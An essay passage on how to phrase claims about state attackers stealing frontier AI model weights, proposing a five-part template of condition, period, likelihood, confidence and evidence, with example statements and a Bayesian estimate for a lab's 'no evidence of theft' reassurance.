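The UK's *National Risk Register* (2025) describes a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk and places its likelihood in one of five bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%. For malicious attacks, the likelihood covers the next two years and depends on the attackers' intent, their capability and the target's vulnerability. Under this method, a weak target alone doesn't make an attack likely. Because the top band starts at 25%, even a scenario in that band may be less likely than not to happen.

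Someone who wants to make a public statement about state attackers could combine these practices by answering five questions:

- **Condition:** does the claim depend on a state trying, or on the lab failing to improve?
- **Period:** by when, or during which months?
- **Likelihood:** what is the chance, in words and numbers?
- **Confidence:** how good is the evidence behind that estimate?
- **Evidence:** what did somebody observe, and what did the speaker assume?

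"Unknown" is an acceptable answer to any of them, as long as the speaker gives it openly.

Consider the sentence "China is inside every American AI lab and downloads their work each night." It has no condition, no evidence and no sign of doubt. A speaker who knew only what was public in early December 2026 could write instead:

> If a leading state ran a serious operation against OpenAI or Anthropic in 2027, it would be likely (55–80%) to get the model weights. We have low confidence in this estimate, which we base on press reports of security reviews and on Anthropic's own account of its defences. We don't know how likely a state is to try, and nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of weights from a frontier lab.

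The 55–80% range is only an example of what a speaker might conclude, since RAND's levels don't convert into an exact probability. A headline would need a shorter version, such as "OpenAI and Anthropic probably couldn't stop a state from stealing their models. It is unknown whether any state is trying." That should be frightening enough to justify a congressional hearing.

Labs need the same test for their reassurances. "We have no evidence that anyone has stolen our models" can be true of a lab that has never looked. Suppose a lab put the chance of a theft during 2026 at 10% before checking its records, and testers had found that its staff would notice about 30% of thefts. After a search that finds nothing, the chance is:

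(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) ≈ 7%

The lab could then tell the public:

> We searched our records for 2026 and found no sign that anyone had copied our model weights. In tests, our staff caught only three of ten attempts to smuggle out a dummy file, so we could have missed a real theft. We think a theft was very unlikely (about 7%). We have low confidence in this figure because our starting estimate was a guess and a state's spies would hide better than our testers did.

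A lab's lawyers may prefer the original sentence. A regulator could remove the temptation to use it by requiring every frontier lab to publish its detection rate, so that no lab would look worse than its rivals for being honest.
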